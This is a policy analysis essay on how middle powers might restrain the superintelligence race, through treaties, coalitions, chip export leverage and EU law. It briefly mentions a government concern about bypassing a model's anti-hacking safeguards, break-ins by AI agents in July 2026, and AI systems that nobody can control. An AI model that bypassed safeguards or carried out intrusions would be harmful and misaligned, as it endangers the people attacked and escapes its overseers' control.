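The treaty would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover even new models that need no more computation than some already in public use. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

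The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect it may later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI, but they want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Other countries would mainly help find chips, control exports and admit inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* adds that members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities building superintelligence.

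The third step is plausible, since most states joined the NPT after the superpowers had agreed on its core. India stayed out, but MIRI argues that a halt could survive without some states if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. The larger difficulty is getting the United States and China to start. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and their plan gives other states few ways to create it.

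### A coalition that acts first

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI with an honest account of what it would take for middle powers to stop the race to superintelligence themselves, although he thinks their plan is unworkable. The plan is based on the premise that these countries can't win the race and that none of them can stop it alone. A middle power that sides with a superpower is betting that its ally will win, keep control of the technology and then respect its sovereignty. According to the plan, most middle powers would therefore be safer if nobody built superintelligence.

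Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of their AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on research, all members would respond together, first with stricter export controls, then with sanctions and finally with complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation among the members. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.

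The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia would easily meet the economic condition, but they have only about 760 million people, less than half the number required. The coalition would need India or several large developing countries, which would have to accept restrictions on a technology they hope to use for growth.

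The plan resembles a climate club, because each new member makes staying outside more costly. A coalition with a fifth of world output would still have a smaller economy than the United States, so its threats would be weakest at first. The agreement would also be far from self-enforcing, because a country that left could keep its American trade and still benefit if the others succeeded. Leicht points to these rewards for defection and to the lack of any way to back down. The plan's supporters accept that economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close. The coalition would then have to threaten nuclear-armed states, which could cause the great-power war it wants to avoid.

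### A club that builds its own AI

*Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that middle powers should share the work of catching up with the United States and China in AI, so that they depend on neither. The two countries host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 leading models in 2024, compared with 13 from everywhere else. The commentary argues that middle powers need reliable access to such models for economic growth and protection against cyberattacks, but that relying on one superpower exposes them to coercion and catching up alone would cost too much.

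The proposed members include the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. They would fund joint research into cheaper ways of building AI and give one another access to their computers. The EU could begin by opening its planned "gigafactories", a €20 billion programme of facilities that would hold up to 100,000 advanced chips. Members could also offer their systems to poorer countries, which often have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

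The gap in resources is very large. Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reported that Mistral, the leading French developer, was seeking funds at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. The club therefore depends heavily on finding a cheaper method, which American and Chinese companies could copy once it became known.

ECFR's proposal for a club leaves regulation until later because most of the proposed members care more about innovation. If the club succeeded, its members would be harder to blackmail, but they might use their independence to join the AI race rather than to demand restraint. The club would also add another developer able to make a catastrophic mistake, which is the kind of situation the unilateralist's curse describes.

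### Who controls the chip supply

Frontier models require advanced chips, and companies outside the United States and China dominate several stages of making them.

| Place | What its companies supply | What limits its leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Every extreme-ultraviolet machine, which prints the smallest circuits | American components, and sales to China |
| Japan | Many of the specialised chemicals, silicon wafers and tools | American military protection, and rival suppliers |
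| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | American military protection, and an American competitor |
| Taiwan | Most of the leading AI chips themselves | American arms, and American tools in its factories |

In principle, one government could cause a severe shortage by stopping exports at its own stage of the supply chain, so it wouldn't need a coalition to have leverage. A coalition would mainly protect that government by spreading the harm from retaliation across its members.

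The Dutch record is the best test of whether such a government can act independently. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet machines and has been unable to sell them to China since 2019 (Fortune, 2024). The Dutch government formally withheld the export licence, but the chairman of the US House of Representatives' committee on China credits the first Trump administration with "successfully pressing" the Dutch (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026).

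The Netherlands and Japan later restricted other equipment, "partly in response to U.S. pressure", according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. In 2024 the Dutch began requiring export licences for two older types of ASML machine that the United States had already blocked for Chinese customers. The United States could block them because ASML uses American suppliers, as Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* explains. The Dutch had some freedom to differ, and for a time they let ASML service machines in China against Washington's wishes.

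The Dutch government has also argued openly against wider export controls. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban sales to China of a whole class of older chipmaking machines and, according to Bits&Chips, create ways to press allies to adopt the same rules. The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) describes a Dutch minister's trip to Washington in June to oppose wider controls. China provided 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. The Netherlands nevertheless joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supplies, while the two governments still disagreed about the bill (Tom's Hardware).

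By Dahl's test, most of this is evidence of American power over the Netherlands. The Dutch have shown that they can delay or soften restrictions, and that they want to sell more machines. Restraining American developers would be much harder for them than restricting China. They would have to cut off Taiwanese, South Korean and American chipmakers, and the United States could respond by withholding the parts ASML needs. No government has yet stopped exports of chips or equipment to demand safer AI.

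Japan's experience also suggests that export controls can lose force as buyers find other suppliers. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan tightened controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. The companies found other sources for some of them, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Finding a substitute for ASML's machines would take much longer, but chips already in data centres would keep working during an embargo.

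These suppliers could contribute more to a treaty that both superpowers wanted. They know how many machines and chips they have sold and to whom, and inspectors would need that information. Leicht agrees that countries important to the chip supply have real leverage, but considers using it against the developers "economically suicidal".

### European law and the other rulebooks

The European Union relies on control over access to its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

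The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. But because the duties concern models that a company places on the European market, they give the Commission much less control over a model that an American company trains and uses only in its own laboratory.

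Schwab and colleagues found nothing equivalent in the other nineteen jurisdictions they mapped. They looked for rules on assessing risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses nearly four times as often as capabilities, so authorities would usually have to wait for harm before acting.

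Companies may also be able to satisfy European rules without changing what they do elsewhere. Privacy law spread beyond Europe partly because firms rebuilt their data systems and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI is different, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra paperwork. They also report the opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. That view is more persuasive for safeguards built in during training than for reports written afterwards.

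Governments outside Europe could copy the EU's binding duties without waiting for a treaty. A developer that already complied with those duties would have little reason to leave Brazil or South Korea over a similar rule.

### When a developer would rather leave

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a quarter of it from customers in a coalition of middle powers. The coalition introduces a testing rule that would cost the developer $5 billion a year to follow. If the developer leaves that market instead, it loses $12.5 billion a year.

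| Situation | Cost of complying | Cost of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testing rule alone | $5 billion | $12.5 billion | Comply |
| The rule also costs the developer a lead it values at $20 billion | $25 billion | $12.5 billion | Leave |
| The same, but the coalition provides 60% of its income | $25 billion | $30 billion | Comply |
| The testing rule alone, but its home government offers $8 billion in contracts if it refuses | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | Leave |

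The coalition can therefore enforce moderately expensive safety work, but probably not a limit that makes the developer fall behind. The developer would lose the $20 billion only if a rival ignored the limit. If all the leading developers needed customers in the coalition, they would all slow down and none would fall behind. But a Chinese company with few customers there could ignore the limit and get ahead.

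The table also overstates what the developer would lose, because it counts income rather than profit. If serving these customers costs $7.5 billion, the developer would lose only $5 billion in profit by leaving the market, the same amount it would spend on obeying the rule. Fines are a weaker threat than the power to remove a model from the market. At the EU's maximum rate, this company would pay $1.5 billion, less than a third of what compliance costs for a year.

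The developer's departure would hurt the coalition too. If the coalition's businesses and governments pay $12.5 billion for services worth $30 billion to them, they would lose $17.5 billion in value, more than the developer would lose in income. Tariffs from the developer's home government might cost them another $10 billion. The risk of a global catastrophe would not fall, because the developer could go on training the same models elsewhere.

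Governments sometimes retaliate when other states tax or regulate their technology companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. But the threat of retaliation doesn't always work. That September the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, despite Trump's warnings about European action against American technology companies.

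### The access suspension of June 2026

Middle powers also depend on the models they want to regulate. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, though older models remained available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government's stated concern was a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking.

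The leaders of the G7 met in France a few days later. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* (2026) describes the allies as unsettled, and Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that they discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement to get around the restrictions. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity to the US government. The commerce secretary kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

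The suspension shows that Washington could cut off a country's access within a day. It doesn't show that Washington would do so to a country that enforced a safety law, because the suspension wasn't punishment for foreign regulation. It also shows how quickly a possessor state can obtain commitments from a developer. Washington's stated reasons for restoring access concerned Anthropic's promises, and there is no public evidence that the allies' complaints affected the decision.

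Access had been unequal before the suspension. Anthropic had first given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to twelve partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than forty other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute also received it, and Anthropic offered it to the EU after talks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) advises middle powers to bargain with AI companies as a bloc, because the companies need their customers' trust and want to avoid economy-wide disruption. Such bargaining might win earlier access or more information about risks. It would be less likely to slow development, because that is a bigger sacrifice for the companies.

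### Leicht's objection

Leicht's main complaint is that safety advocates, his term for people who campaign against catastrophic AI risk, treat middle powers as tools for influencing the United States and China and neglect the middle powers' own needs. He argues that this approach fails because the US government won't let foreigners regulate American developers. European rules worked best when specialists could write them with little political attention, but AI now attracts a great deal. He praises the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice but expects companies to call on the US government if enforcement becomes burdensome.

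He also thinks the strategy backfires. In his view, American politicians have come to associate AI safety with European regulation, while governments elsewhere distrust advisers who want them to use their limited bargaining power on a global mission. He would prefer these advisers to help middle powers defend themselves against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, protect their workers' incomes and avoid wars over the new technology.

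The simplest reply is that survival is also a national interest. Leicht acknowledges this argument but says nobody has had much success persuading people of it. The leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September 2026 were at least willing to make the argument in public, although signing required little of them. The better defences Leicht proposes instead can limit the damage from criminals who use AI, but they may not help against a system that nobody can control.

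Schwab and colleagues reply that the published record is too limited to settle the question. Their finding that few of the rules they mapped bind developers supports Leicht in one respect, but they argue that countries can close gaps in their laws before any international agreement. They accept that middle powers acting individually can't write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, and suggest that these countries build the testing and reporting arrangements such treaties would need.

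Leicht's warning about retaliation is stronger than his claim about damage to reputations, which he supports mostly with his own reading of American politics. He also allows that richer and better-prepared middle powers could influence AI development later, so he disagrees only slightly with the capability club's supporters. His disagreement with the coalition's supporters is partly about timing, because they expect the chance to stop superintelligence to disappear before middle powers become strong.

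### Could the superpowers choose to pause?

Middle powers would need much less leverage if the superpowers already had a selfish reason to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to argue that this is possible. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. There is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both states if the winner raced, and no chance if the winner paused.

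The value of winning safely is 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs each state C. If P is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is large, racing adds less to a state's chance of winning. The model gives these results for two evenly matched states.

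| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Each state pauses whatever its rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't. Roussel and colleagues call this range the world of "Trust". In an uneven race where the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning and σ is 0.1, the leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7.

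Middle powers aren't players in this model, but it suggests ways they could help without making threats. In the range where trust matters, inspectors and monitoring could assure each superpower that the other had stopped. Credible research on the danger could raise governments' estimates of C, and an agreement to share the benefits of AI could reduce W.

The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, a pause is perfectly safe and still lets one state win a safe superintelligence later, which makes it much more attractive than an indefinite ban. Real governments can choose many levels of caution and change their minds, and they answer to voters and companies. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and expect that adding more competing states would make pausing less attractive. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control consists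 largely of open letters, polls and summits, which are weak guides to what a government would give up. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper shows that racing isn't always the rational choice, but it doesn't establish whether pausing is now rational for Washington and Beijing.

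### Preparing for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments are unlikely to agree on strict rules before a serious failure. The United States doesn't want international limits on its industry, China won't let outsiders examine confidential models, and middle powers worry about losing access. A serious failure could briefly change these positions, and the states that had prepared would then have the most influence over the new rules.

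They recommend that governments draft treaties in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable AI risks, and give their AI safety institutes legal authority to act in an emergency. They also recommend that companies and governments develop ways to shut down or repair a dangerous model and share information about failures, and that diplomats and experts set up private channels before they need them. Chatham House's later commentary suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for these channels.

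Wilkinson and colleagues use the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as an example. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on emergency help. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the talks, which supports the case for preparation. But a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants, a harder subject, followed only in 1994. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning that a crisis doesn't guarantee cooperation.

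This approach suits middle powers because they can do much of the work without a superpower's consent, and it costs far less than an embargo. It would not protect against a first disaster that is too large to recover from. Governments may also treat preparation as a reason to put off rules they could adopt now.

The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 were a mild test of how well governments had prepared. No group of states had a draft treaty with thresholds and inspection rules that it was willing to support, so leaders who wanted to act had no specific terms to propose to the United States and China.
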